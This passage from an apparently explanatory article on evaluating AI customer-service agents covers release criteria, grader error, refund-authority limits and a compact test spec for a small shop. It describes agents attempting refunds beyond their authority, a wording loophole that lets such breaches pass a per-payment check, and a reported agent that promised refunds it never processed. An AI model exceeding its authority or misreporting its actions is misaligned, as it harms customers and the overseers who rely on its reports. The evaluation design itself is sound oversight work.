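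The fifth row shows a fault in the specification. A grader that fails 90% of bad trials meets the validity condition, yet correcting for its errors turns a pass into a fail. The airline could require a more accurate grader or apply the 80% minimum to the corrected score. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar safeguard. Its acceptance rule subtracts one allowance for evaluator error and another for chance before comparing a result with the rule's margin.

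Counting blocked attempts makes no difference here because version 8 already failed on authority. It would have mattered if the agent had completed no breaches. Banerjee and colleagues count prohibited attempts that the tool rejects.

The wording of R1 has the most worrying effect. If R1 is worded "per payment", the agent behaves as before, but the $90 and $40 refunds on A-417 are both allowed and version 8 gets a full release. A code grader that checks each payment separately would have the same effect even if R1 were worded correctly.

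The last row is based on a real mistake. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which refunds may be "$500 or less", but the code that enforces the limit allows only amounts below 500. Suppose the airline makes the same mistake, and six of the 300 capability tasks call for a refund of exactly $100 that version 8 used to handle correctly. Version 8's average falls to 82%, the standard deviation rises to 34 points, and the version fails. One task at exactly $100.00 and another at $100.01 would catch the mistake.

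### What a small team can leave out

A small online shop can't write 1,400 tasks, but it can use its bug tracker and support queue to find the 20 to 50 that Anthropic suggests, starting with the failures that affect users most. Early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, so a small suite can detect them. Similarly, staff at LangChain, which makes software for building agents, use their own agents every day and treat each error as an opportunity to write a test, according to *How we build evals for Deep Agents*.

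Forty tasks can't support the airline's criteria, however. Even if the two versions scored exactly the same and the standard deviation was 14 points, the shop could rule out only a loss of more than 3.6 points. Forty clean authority scenarios would leave a possible breach rate of 7%. The shop should therefore drop the authority test and keep the authority limit, by having a person approve every refund. Its whole specification could then be this short:

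```yaml
decision: switch to the new model?      # the shop's owner decides
system: model, prompt and tool versions for old and new
tasks: 40 real failures                 # in 10, the right answer is no
trials: 3 per task and version, on a copy of the shop's database
limit: no refund without a person's approval    # the payment tool enforces it
graders: a script for the database, a person for the replies
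block_if: any unapproved refund, or a task drops from 3 passes to 1 or 0
afterwards: every new complaint becomes a task
```

The blocking rule needs no statistics, but it reliably catches only severe damage. If a task's success rate falls to 20%, the new version will trigger the rule on that task 90% of the time, compared with only 10% if the rate falls to 80%. False alarms are rare for a reliable agent. If the new version succeeds 98% of the time on each of the 40 tasks, the chance of a false alarm is about 5%.

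The shop can also do without a model grader, because one version produces 120 transcripts, which a person can read in about six hours at three minutes each. The script should compare the refunds the agent promised with those it requested and those that reached the customer. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that an agent in an early vending-machine experiment promised refunds it never processed.

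A simulated customer is also optional. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that language models are unreliable stand-ins for human users. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which covers customer-service agents in production, uses simulation only as a limited screening step. A colleague who plays the customer for an afternoon may be more convincing, although the two versions will face slightly different conversations.

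Tasks drawn from past failures are harder than ordinary requests, so the shop shouldn't quote the agent's score on them as its success rate on ordinary requests. The shop can put off writing 600 authority scenarios until it wants the agent to pay refunds without asking.
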